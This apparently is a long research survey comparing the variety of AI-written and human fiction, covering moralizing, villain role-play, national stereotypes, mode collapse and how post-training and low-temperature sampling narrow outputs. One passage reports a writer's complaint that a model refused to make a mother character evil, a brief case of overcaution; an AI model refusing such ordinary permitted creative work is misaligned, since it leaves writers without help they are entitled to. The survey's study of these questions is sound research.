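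The test compared 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes with stories that GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored significantly higher in both sets, by more than six points in the comparison with LLaMA-3. The scores also reflect something readers notice. When four people rated how surprising they found the segments of nine LLaMA-3 stories, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the scores.

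The score compares a human plot only with the model's continuations, not with what other people would have written. It therefore shows that the model seldom produces the human's plot, but not whether a second human would. It also can't distinguish a plot the model rarely produces from one it never produces. If an event has a 1% chance of appearing in each continuation, it will be missing from all 20 about 82% of the time. The researchers also generated the continuations with a setting that limits each step to the most probable tokens, up to half of the total probability. This excludes many of the less likely continuations before the score is calculated.

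D K and Hatzel filled part of this gap by also comparing human stories with one another. To measure self-similarity, they compared a reference story with two candidates, one from the same source (the same model, or another person if the reference is human) and one from a different source. If sources made no difference, the same-source candidate would be chosen as more similar half the time.

The full comparison involved 53,240 such choices, far too many for human judges, so GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and a program measured which candidate was closer. The same-source candidate won between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the larger models. It won 73.9% of the time for Kimi K2.5, 62.6% for a small model called OLMo that had not yet gone through preference training, and 30.8% for human writers.

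The human figure is below 50% because the competing candidate always came from a model and was often the closer match. It rose to 50% when the only competitors were three versions of the small OLMo model and the researchers counted only an automated judge's most confident choices. D K and Hatzel interpret this to mean that the small model's stories were so unlike human ones that neither candidate was close. The 30.8% figure would therefore change with other models.

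### One model against many authors

Comparing two stories from one model with stories by two people is unfair, because the model's stories have, in a sense, a single author, and a person who answered the same prompt twice might repeat herself too. Both studies also compared different models with different people, which is fairer. When the reference came from one model, D K and Hatzel's human annotators chose another model's story over a human one 91.1% of the time, in 28 comparisons. Xu and colleagues scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of LLaMA-3's own. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the forum stories, so LLaMA-3's plots recurred in GPT-4's writing almost as often as in LLaMA-3's.

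Different models learn from overlapping text, so they are less independent than different authors. Commissioning stories from five models instead of one therefore adds much less variety to a collection than five independent sources would.

A related complaint, which is harder to answer, is that human authors bring their own lives to a prompt, whereas a model given only a bare instruction falls back on its default. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,400 opening chapters for novels that might compete for a literary prize. For each chapter, the model also received a biography, chosen at random from 233, of an imaginary author who resembled a real novelist. Wilkens then used cosine similarity to compare the chapters with 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. Cosine similarity is higher when two texts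 have more similar numerical representations.

| Texts | Average similarity within the group |
|---|---|
| Prize-listed human novels | 0.635 |
| GPT-5 chapters written with biographies | 0.580 |
| GPT-5 chapters written from a bare instruction | 0.682 |

The generated chapters with biographies were less alike than the human novels, which is the best evidence here against the claim that generated fiction must be narrow. But some of the difference may come from the method. Wilkens represented each novel by an average over the whole book and each generated text by a single chapter, and averaging tends to make texts look more alike. He found that a novel's opening is a good guide to the whole book, but that doesn't show that openings are as similar to one another as whole novels are.

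Generated stories can also be varied without covering the same range as human ones. The average similarity between the generated chapters and the human novels was 0.541, lower than the similarity within either group, so at least some of the extra variety lay outside the range of the human books. Chapters that shared a biography were much more alike, at 0.71, so much of the variety seems to have come from the biographies, which were drawn from the careers of real authors. How similar a model's stories are therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the other studies here mostly tested models without such help.

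### More moralizing, less ambiguity

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how human and generated stories differ in content. The researchers started with 10,272 published short stories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a writing prompt from each one, and five models wrote their own stories from the same prompts, for a total of 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each. GPT-5.1 compared a sample of 600 stories and proposed questions whose answers might differ between sources. After the researchers removed duplicates, 304 questions remained, such as how often a story jumps in time or whether its narrator addresses the reader. Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story.

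Several of the clearest differences concern morality:

| Feature | Human stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| The story presents the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| The main conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
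| Weight given to moral or philosophical questions (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.68 |

The generated stories gave moral questions more weight than the human-written stories did, but they tended to supply the answers and left less uncertainty about whether the protagonist did right. In the story of the nurse, the narrator would explain what her decision teaches, and readers would have less reason to doubt that decision.

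The models wrote ambivalent protagonists less often than human authors did. Most of the human stories had one, so this is not an example of a rare feature disappearing before a common one.

Research on villains suggests the same. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The model was given a character profile and a scene, which it continued in character. A second model looked for inconsistencies with the profile and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score starts at 5 and falls as these ratings add up, with a small bonus for longer dialogue.

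| Moral level | Average fidelity | Share of the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

The last column refers to the 54,591 portrayals from which the researchers drew their test. Villains are rare there, but egoists are more common than paragons, and the models played egoists almost as badly as villains. The largest drop by far is between characters who mean well and characters who put themselves first. A bias against bad behaviour fits this pattern better than a simple loss of rare items, and Yi and colleagues attribute it to safety training.

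The models often made the error of replacing manipulation with open hostility. In one scene, a queen who is a master of deception tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two trade insults and threats until the scene became a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, the best-scoring model for villains, kept it a battle of wits. The characters in Opus's version are still hostile, but a reader can't learn from the scene how a manipulator works. *Fabula* (2026), a project to build a writing assistant with writers, quotes a writer who had a more direct version of the problem, in which a model refused to make a mother character evil.

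There are reasons to be cautious about the fidelity scores. A model assigned them, and no human actors or writers attempted the same scenes, so villains might be harder for anyone to play. The pattern is also less clear for individual traits than in the averages. Loyal characters drew heavier penalties than manipulative ones at every moral level where both appeared. Playing a character in a given scene also differs from inventing one, so the test can't show whether a model that plays villains badly would leave them out of its own stories.

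### A thin tail

Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story was. They treated the answers to the narrative questions about it as coordinates and calculated its average distance to its 25 nearest neighbours. The more unusual a story's combination of features, the larger this distance. Of the human stories, 24.7% were among the rarest tenth of all stories, compared with 7.1% of the generated ones. For the rarest hundredth, the figures were 3.0% and 0.6%. Among the six stories written from each prompt, the human story was the rarest 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

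These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because five-sixths of the stories in the pool came from models. Even if human and generated stories were equally varied but differed in kind, a generated story would have more close neighbours because there are more generated stories, and the human ones would look rarer. Measuring how far stories lie from the average of their own source avoids most of this problem. By that measure, the human stories were still about a fifth more spread out than those of a typical model, a smaller difference than 24.7% against 7.1%.

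The models do generate some rare stories. In a test set of 8,262 stories, the rarest 1% contained 42 human stories and 41 generated ones. The set had five times as many generated stories as human ones, so a generated story was about a fifth as likely to be that rare. Someone could therefore get as many rare stories from these models as from human writers by generating five times as many stories, provided they could recognize the rare ones.

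Gemini wrote 14 of the 41 generated stories, DeepSeek wrote 11, and Claude and GPT wrote five each. But the measure records only how isolated a story is, not whether the 41 generated stories resemble the 42 human ones. A collection could have plenty of unusual stories and still lack the unusual things that people write.

### National, religious and minority perspectives

In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities (*AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, 2025). The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed each time. Across the countries they examined, most of the stories shared a plot in which someone lives in or returns to a small town or village, finds that the community has lost touch with its heritage, and puts things right by organizing an event such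 as a festival. Local details varied, with fjords in the Norwegian stories and olive trees in the Palestinian ones. Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines".

The moral outlook of the shared plot is that belonging matters more than leaving, and that talking settles conflicts. The best-known Norwegian folktales have a different outlook. In them, Askeladden (the Ash Lad) leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. Some protagonists of the generated Indian stories leave their village for an education, but many of them return.

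Rettberg and Wigers read the Palestinian and Israeli stories closely to see how they treat a conflict that festivals can't settle. Most of the Israeli stories involve a friendship with an Arab neighbour or a family with one Jewish and one Arab parent, and the opponents are vague figures, such as masked individuals who attack a work of art or a developer who wants an olive grove. The Palestinian stories are more direct. In one, soldiers with batons attack a group of young men, and the struggle is still going on at the end. In another, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, but years of vigils, murals and poetry lead to a peace agreement and the villagers return home. Words such as "gun" and "kill" do not appear in the Palestinian stories. War fiction has long explored whether violence can ever be a justified answer to violence, but that question hardly seems to come up here.

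Rettberg and Wigers studied only one small model with one bare prompt, and they ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. They had no matching set of human stories from the same countries. Human storytelling can also be formulaic. They cite a newspaper analysis of 424 films from the American company Hallmark, in which 40% of the plots involved the heroine returning to the small town where she grew up. Their study does show that changing the nationality in a prompt can alter a story's scenery while leaving its moral structure almost unchanged.

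Changing the language can have a larger effect. In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small models generate roughly 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, with every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions and several other attributes. In the two larger models' stories, girls were more often caring and cooperative than boys in all eight languages. Other patterns varied by language. For one of these two models, the gender differences in English had little in common with those in several other languages, or were even reversed, so checking only English would have been misleading.

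The smallest of the three models showed almost no difference between boys and girls. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the model's smaller vocabulary and generic plots rather than to fairness. A model can score well on a test for stereotypes by writing little that is specific about any character, which is a reason to measure coverage and bias separately.

Evidence about religion comes mainly from outside fiction. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested 27 models on 150 everyday ethical questions, according to the summary in *JaleesBench* (2026). The models often failed to mention religion where people considered it relevant, and even non-religious people saw some relevance in it. The models mentioned it more readily for abstract questions about existence than for practical problems. If the same pattern carries over to stories, characters might discuss God at a funeral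 but never consult their faith about a debt or a divorce. This is a guess, because the study tested answers to questions, not fiction.

Models also have defaults when they invent people. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models mostly made the people they described Christian or religiously unaffiliated. This partly matches the American population, so the models may be reproducing the most common options in one country.

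Naming a minority identity in the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. Wilkens summarizes a 2025 study by Roland and colleagues that simulated 101 authors modelled on real ones. The output flattened the differences within each racial group. Prompts that reduced the models' fixation on race often removed race from the writing altogether, so the individual perspective was lost either way. Writers who tried the assistant in *Fabula* also complained of stereotypical Western biases in its scripts, and one argued that only someone from a culture should judge writing about it.

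Several of these studies have no matched set of stories by authors from the groups concerned, so they are better evidence of stereotyping than of how many perspectives the models have lost.

### Doubts about the labels and the prompts

Models did much of the labelling in this research, and their labels may differ from those people would give. The checks that exist are encouraging but small. For *StoryScope*, two people answered 240 of the questions for 12 stories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemini's agreement with them averaged 0.84, compared with 0.74 between the two people. D K and Hatzel's automated method matched human choices 82% of the time, while pairs of human annotators matched each other 86% of the time. On only 20 pairs of segments, GPT-4's judgements about recurring plots had a correlation of 0.85 with the average of four people's.

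High agreement overall can hide errors on unusual material. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defined 34 plot functions for Chinese web fiction, such as a hidden enemy's exposure or a hero's loss of memory, and asked seven models to find the ten that occur in two human passages. The best models had an accuracy of 36%, and most models did considerably worse on rare functions than on common ones. The test was tiny, and the categories were new to the models. But if the weakness is general, automated labels will miss some unusual elements of any story, and would probably understate the variety of human fiction more than that of generated fiction.

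A different error could exaggerate the moral contrast. Generated stories tend to state their themes, which makes it easy for a labelling model to decide whether the protagonist did right. A human author may have an equally firm view but leave it unstated, and the model may then label the story ambivalent. Some of the gap between 59% and 38% could therefore be a difference in explicitness. The published list of core features also leaves out those on which human and generated stories agree, because GPT-5.1 proposed the features to tell the sources apart and the list includes only those with a sizeable gap.

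The prompts in *StoryScope* raise another difficulty, because Gemini derived them from the human stories. Each prompt preserves the main characters, setting and thematic direction of a human story, so the generated stories start from 10,272 different human starting points. The models might have been far more repetitive if they had devised their own prompts.

Prompts based on existing human stories also put models at a disadvantage. A short prompt leaves out the subplots, flashbacks and stray details that make the original unusual, and a model can hardly be expected to restore them. A prompt that mentions a theme may also lead the model to state it outright. The human authors wrote without these prompts. D K and Hatzel's study avoids this problem because the forum's users wrote in response to the same prompts that the models received.

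Selection also affects the comparisons. Editors had already chosen the human stories in *StoryScope* for published anthologies, and D K and Hatzel used only forum stories with at least 100 upvotes. The models' stories were not filtered in this way. If editors and readers favour originality, selection gave the human stories an advantage that has little to do with how people write on average.

These weaknesses make the exact percentages unreliable, but they probably do not explain the whole difference. The forum studies do not depend on inferred prompts, and D K and Hatzel's human annotators found the same pattern as the automated judges, though in a much smaller sample.

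### Is unusual structure a sign of moral rarity?

A moral tail case is rare because of the situation or judgement it contains. The rarity measure in *StoryScope* mostly reflects a story's structure: the order of events, the number of places, the amount of dialogue, and how much the ending changes the meaning of earlier scenes. A story can easily be rare by one standard and not the other. A detective story that runs backwards through four decades and ends with the murderer in prison may be structurally rare but morally conventional. Kafka's story about the policeman is short, chronological and has only two characters, yet GPT-4 did not come close to its ending in 100 attempts.

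The moral features are also too coarse to tell individual cases apart. One question is whether a story presents its protagonist's choices as clearly positive, ambivalent or clearly negative. The nurse who keeps quiet about her brother and the nurse who takes the blame for him would probably both count as ambivalent, although one ending is three times as common as the other among the 100 authors. A model could match the human figure of 59% without ever writing the ending in which the nurse takes the blame.

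Structure might still be a rough guide to ambivalence. Russell and colleagues observe that linear plots, tight chains of cause and effect, and explicit themes often go together in generated fiction. A writer who avoids a tidy plot may be more likely to avoid a tidy moral. But even if human and generated stories differ in both structure and ambivalence, the two traits may not be related within either group. Human stories could be more unusual in structure and more ambivalent on average, even if the most unusual ones were no more ambivalent than the rest.

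A direct test would need readers to describe the moral problem in each of many human and generated stories, without a fixed list, and then group descriptions of the same problem. Researchers could then count how many of the rare human problems appear in the generated stories and check whether those problems tend to occur in structurally rare stories. The closest existing evidence is still Russo and colleagues' comparison of verdicts on real dilemmas, where the models relied on a much narrower set of values than people did. The study measured the variety of judgements directly, but the people in the dilemmas had supplied the situations, so it could not show whether a model would have thought of them.

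## Where the sameness comes from

Most of the comparisons that found generated stories less varied than human ones tested assistants, which first learn to predict human text and then go through post-training. The loss of variety could have begun at either stage. If it begins with prediction, learning to imitate human stories averages them, and any model that learns this way will write a narrower range of stories. If it begins in post-training, it results from choices that developers could make differently.

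The obvious test is to compare a model before and after post-training. Few companies release the earlier versions, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models, along with the training data, so much of the evidence comes from OLMo. OLMo's post-training usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Finally, reinforcement learning mainly rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

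### One model at four stages

*Narrative Flattening* followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through these stages. The researchers took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from an amateur website, and cut each one off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Every version of the model wrote five continuations from each cut, and the researchers compared these with the author's own text. One program labelled the main emotion of each sentence, with "conflict" covering anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. Another converted the style of each continuation into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how much style varied from story to story.

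These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Who wrote the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral | Style variance across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 20.0% | 21.0% | 28.7% | 1 |
| Base model | 46.7% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 6.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.6% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 0.8 |
| After preference training | 8.4% | 13.6% | 43.1% | 0.5 |
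| After reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 13.0% | 45.1% | 0.5 |

Neither the base model nor the final model writes the average *New Yorker* story. The base model's stories have more than twice the human share of conflict and six times the variety. If imitation produced an average, they would have about the human share of conflict and less variety than the human stories. The final model's stories do lack variety, but they cluster away from the human average, with well under half the human share of conflict.

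One workshop story shows the difference on a small scale. A painter wakes after a painted room has seemed to enter his real life. The author has him smell bacon and conclude that Paul is making breakfast. The base model has him wake in terror, and the final model has him sit up feeling strangely refreshed.

Post-training mostly removed anger, disapproval, surprise and curiosity from the final model's continuations. Fear and sadness were slightly more common than in the human continuations, and warmth was only slightly less common. The loss of anger and disapproval could matter for moral fiction, since characters usually express blame through them.

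The final model's style also barely changed with whose story it was continuing. The human *New Yorker* stories differed sharply in style from the workshop and amateur ones, by 0.61 on the researchers' measure of distance. The largest distance between the final model's continuations of the same three groups was 0.01. A faithful imitator would have kept the groups distinct, because the opening of a story is strong evidence of how the rest is likely to sound.

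### How much of this is due to training?

The sixfold figure partly reflects how the researchers sampled and measured the text. They used a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable words more likely and so increases the base model's variety. Its continuations also averaged only about 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the human authors, and style estimates based on fewer sentences are noisier. When the researchers based each estimate on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell to 2.5 times the human level, while the later versions stayed well below the human level.

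Another problem is that the base model saw only the story so far, while the other versions were also told to continue it in the same style. The researchers therefore gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. In a matched comparison on the *New Yorker* stories, this alone cut its style variance from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7. The instruction may therefore account for most of the apparent loss of stylistic variety at the first stage. It does not explain the further drop to between 0.3 and 0.4 after preference training, or the change in emotion. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 79% of the base model's sentences without the instruction and 69% with it, but only 21% of the final model's.

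Two other results avoid these problems. The first is from the workshop and amateur stories, where the base model came much closer to the human authors. In the workshop stories, conflict made up 12% of the model's sentences and 11% of the human authors', and the model's style variance was 75% of theirs. In the amateur stories, conflict made up 10% of sentences for both, and the model's style variance was 95% of the human level. The base model still wrote about twice as many sentences of surprise or curiosity as people did. Post-training roughly halved the share of conflict in both groups and cut style variance to about half the human level in the workshop stories and about a third in the amateur ones.

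The second compares the model only with itself. The researchers measured how much the five continuations of the same opening differed in style. The variance was 83% of the base model's after fine-tuning and 37% after preference training. The fine-tuned and preference-trained versions received identical prompts and wrote continuations of similar length, so the drop between them is about the clearest sign in these data that preference training narrows what a model writes.

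Other model families don't fully fit this pattern. The base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 had only 39% to 47% of the human style variance on the *New Yorker* stories, so most of the variety was lost before post-training. Post-training lowered the figure to 9% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen, and barely changed it for Llama. It also brought the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in all three to within about two percentage points of the human figure, whereas OLMo's ended up far below it. A base model can therefore be narrower than its sources, at least when they are professional fiction, and a post-trained model can come close to the human average on some measures.

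### Imitating many people or two models

Supervised fine-tuning is also imitation, but of a much smaller group of sources. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show how much this matters in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 versions of a smaller OLMo model on 15 tasks, including writing stories from prompts on a Reddit forum. Each version produced 16 outputs per prompt, and the researchers calculated how many distinct outputs these amounted to. Sixteen copies of one story count as one, and 16 stories with nothing in common count as 16.

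The base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 distinct ones. Two of the post-trained lines, Think and Instruct, ended at about 2.6. Think was fine-tuned on 2.3 million examples from just two other AI models. Averaged over all 15 tasks, it lost 62% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference training. Instruct was fine-tuned from the narrowed Think model on examples from more sources, which reduced the loss to 38%, but preference training then removed another 23%.

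A third line skipped both stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its stories were about as varied as the base model's but no better, winning about half of the comparisons. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because none of the rewards concerned creative writing.

The stage at which variety disappears depends on the data, so preference training is not the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on examples does not inherently narrow a model. The result can be more or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the dataset. A model that imitates two AI models inherits their narrowness, but that reason for sameness is absent when a model imitates many authors.

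The loss is easy to miss when reading. In the Think line, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the story prompts while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model told similar stories in many different words. Its losses were also among the largest on questions where people's values differ. On PRISM, a dataset that covers contested topics, it lost 78% of the base model's variety.

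### Elias and the lighthouse

Mode collapse is most visible when the prompt contains almost no detail. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of the request "Write a story" to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Anthropic's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

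If the models had learned this from people, the words should be common in what people write. Hamilton and Mimno counted them in recent novels and in OLMo's training data:

| Occurrences per million words | "Elias" | "Elara" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 generated stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo's web text | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
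| Stories in OLMo's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

The name "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in published novels. A faithful sample of human fiction would hardly ever include it, and neither would a story assembled from the most popular human choices, because plenty of other names are more popular. Elias the lighthouse keeper is therefore not the average character of the human fiction the models learned from.

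It is less clear where he does come from. The paper's abstract points to preference data, which does contain the words, but according to the body of the paper they are too rare there to explain the effect. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data contain any of the 11 words. The share rises with each stage, from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, but all are far below 88.3%.

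Frequency may be the wrong measure, though, because preference training learns from the difference between the better and the worse answer in each pair, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the better ones. Training would strongly favor a name found in 8% of the preferred stories and 2% of the rejected ones, but not a name found in 8% of both. They also did not give the same requests to a base model, so the study cannot show at which stage the lighthouse appears.

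They speculate that models learn to avoid risky material. Many stories in the post-training data are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult content. If alignment training discourages both, models may be left with stories about gentle craftsmen in unnamed villages. As with the villains that models play badly, the other stories would then be missing because of their content and not because they are rare.

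### How a reward can act like a low temperature

Even a perfectly executed round of preference training can concentrate a model's output. In the standard theory, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result is

new probability of a story ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Now suppose that raters reward quality but also have a slight liking for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

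reward = quality + α × log(old probability)

Here α measures how strong the liking is. Putting the second formula into the first gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several stories are equally good, the quality term cancels out and only the power γ remains, which acts on whole stories like a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose the nurse's three endings are equally good and α equals β. Then γ is 2, and the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%, as they did at temperature 0.5. This time the change is in the model itself, so even at temperature 1 the nurse takes the blame in only 2% of the stories, rather than the authors' 10%.

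To test for this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability than the other answer, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above. The researchers link this to findings in psychology that people like things that are familiar and easy to take in.

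This is good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is strong enough to explain the sameness of generated fiction. The estimate uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 500-token story, an α of 0.57 in the estimate becomes about 0.001 in the formula. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.01, which would barely change the shares of the three endings. The ratings were also for helpful answers, not fiction, and people may want more or less familiarity from a story than from a set of instructions.

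Preference training can do the same thing even when raters have no liking for the familiar. Suppose 60% of raters prefer ending A, in which the nurse reports her brother, to either of the others because they think she is right. In the usual model of preferences, A's reward is then higher than each of the others' by the logarithm of 60/40. With β at 0.1, the first formula multiplies A's odds against each of the others by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A's share rises from 60% to 99%, and C's falls from 10% to 0.3%. The 40% of raters who disagreed have almost no influence on the result. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, and Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a single reward turned a majority preference into near-total dominance.

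This second route may be more serious for moral tail cases. Typicality bias works against unusual text of any kind, while a majority vote works specifically against judgements that most raters reject, even if people often write about them. Collecting more ratings would not help with either, because a larger sample of the same raters would only measure the same tastes more precisely.

Neither mechanism by itself explains why models choose the name Elias. Sharpening makes the most likely names even more likely, but Elias is far from the most common name in human fiction. Something must first have made it a likely name for the hero of a story written on request, perhaps fine-tuning on stories by other models, where such names are already common. Sharpening would then turn even a small lead into a large one. If one name is twice as likely as each of 20 others, it starts with a 9% share. With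 γ at 5, its share rises to 62%.

### Is the lost variety worth having?

Much of the base model's variety may not have been worth keeping, though the case for blaming post-training assumes that it was. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A story that changes subject halfway through or breaks down into fragments differs from every other story, but it doesn't add a moral perspective that a reader could use.

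Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose counting only variety among outputs of sufficient quality. For stories, they score each pair as

useful variety = quality of the first × quality of the second × difference between them

with each factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and differ by 0.8, while an assistant's have a quality of 0.8 and differ by only 0.4. The base model scores 0.07 and the assistant 0.26, although its stories are half as different from one another.

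Something like this happened in a comparison of base and post-trained Llama models on 100 story prompts. The preference-trained models did much worse than the base models on plain difference but clearly better on useful variety, where they also did better than models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Useful variety is the more sensible measure for many purposes, since a person who wants five story ideas has no use for five incoherent ones.

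But quality enters the formula twice and difference only once, so a large gain in quality can hide a large loss of range. The researchers could separate the two for computer programs, because it is easy to check whether a program works. Among working programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones, and they scored higher overall only because more of their programs worked. They had no such test for stories. Karouzos and colleagues similarly separated quality from variety in six tasks with checkable answers, and the results varied widely. On one test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety came from narrowing among correct answers, compared with 38% on a programming test.

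Both studies scored story quality with the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, which has itself been through post-training. If it shares the common preference for familiar text, it will score some stories low for being strange rather than bad, and the studies will underestimate the base models' useful variety. Human readers might agree with it about most of the base models' stories but still find a few that it wrongly rejected.

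How much this matters depends on what the stories are for and how far post-training has gone. Suppose only a tenth of a base model's stories are readable, but those keep the authors' proportions. A batch of 1,000 then contains about ten readable stories in which the nurse takes the blame. An assistant whose stories are all readable would produce about 22 in a batch of the same size if training has sharpened the proportions as a temperature of 0.5 would, but only about three if the preference of a 60% majority of raters has had its full effect.

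## How a model can outperform the people it imitates

Sharpening a model's output distribution makes both rare stories and rare mistakes rarer, so it can narrow the output while also making it better than the writing the model learned from. Researchers have worked out in some detail when this happens, but nearly all their tests use chess or invented facts, where some answers are plainly better than others. This is less true of fiction, and some of the results apply to it better than others.

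### Why faithful imitation never beats the best author

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 study introduced transcendence, start with k authors and a score for every possible answer to every prompt. An author's overall score R is the average over the prompts and over everything that author might write. A model transcends its sources if

R(model) > max[R(author 1), R(author 2), …, R(author k)]

where max means the highest of the scores in brackets. The researchers assume that the model has unlimited data and can fit any distribution, so it learns the mixture exactly. If every author contributes equally to every prompt, its score is

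R(mixture) = (1/k) × [R(author 1) + R(author 2) + … + R(author k)]

A model that samples from the mixture at temperature 1 can't score higher on average than its best author, because an average can't be higher than its largest member. If two equally represented authors' stories average 6 and 8 points out of 10, the model's will average 7. More data or a larger model would not help, because the proof assumes the model fits the mixture perfectly.

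The proof applies only when the score is an average over single outputs. It does not cover variety, which is a property of a batch. If each author writes only one ending, plain sampling from the model easily produces more variety than any one of them.

At a lower temperature, the model no longer reproduces the mixture, and the limit no longer applies. Suppose two chess players each find the right move in some position 45% of the time. Otherwise, each always makes the same blunder, but the two players' blunders differ. In the mixture, the right move has a probability of 45% and each blunder has a probability of 27.5%. At a temperature near 0, the model always plays the right move, although both players usually get it wrong.

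Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. They prove that a model transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best author. That condition can fail when the most popular answer is a bad one, and lowering the temperature then makes the model worse.

### Chess games by weak players

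The researchers tested the theory with small models trained on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data contained the moves and results as text, without the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating.

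At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than its sources.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. One would expect this if the model had stopped making occasional blunders but had not discovered a better way to play.

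Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources were less varied. On this view, a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The choice of moves was indeed less varied in the data with the higher cut-off, in positions that came up often enough to compare. Another possible explanation is that 1500 is close to the limit for a model of this size that isn't shown the board, since two models with quite different sources both ended up at about that rating.

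If the researchers are right, voting should improve on amateur fiction more than on professional fiction, because something that few other writers would do is often a mistake in a beginner's work but more likely to be deliberate in an accomplished novelist's.

### What voting removes from a story

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route denoising and distinguish it from two others, selection and generalization. To test all three, they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by some 54,500 facts, so no model could have encountered the facts before. They had simulated experts, each with partial knowledge of this world, write paragraphs about it, and then trained language models on those paragraphs.

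In the denoising test, every expert was equally likely to write about any fact, and each made mistakes independently. When 100 experts were each right on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts, as the proof predicts.

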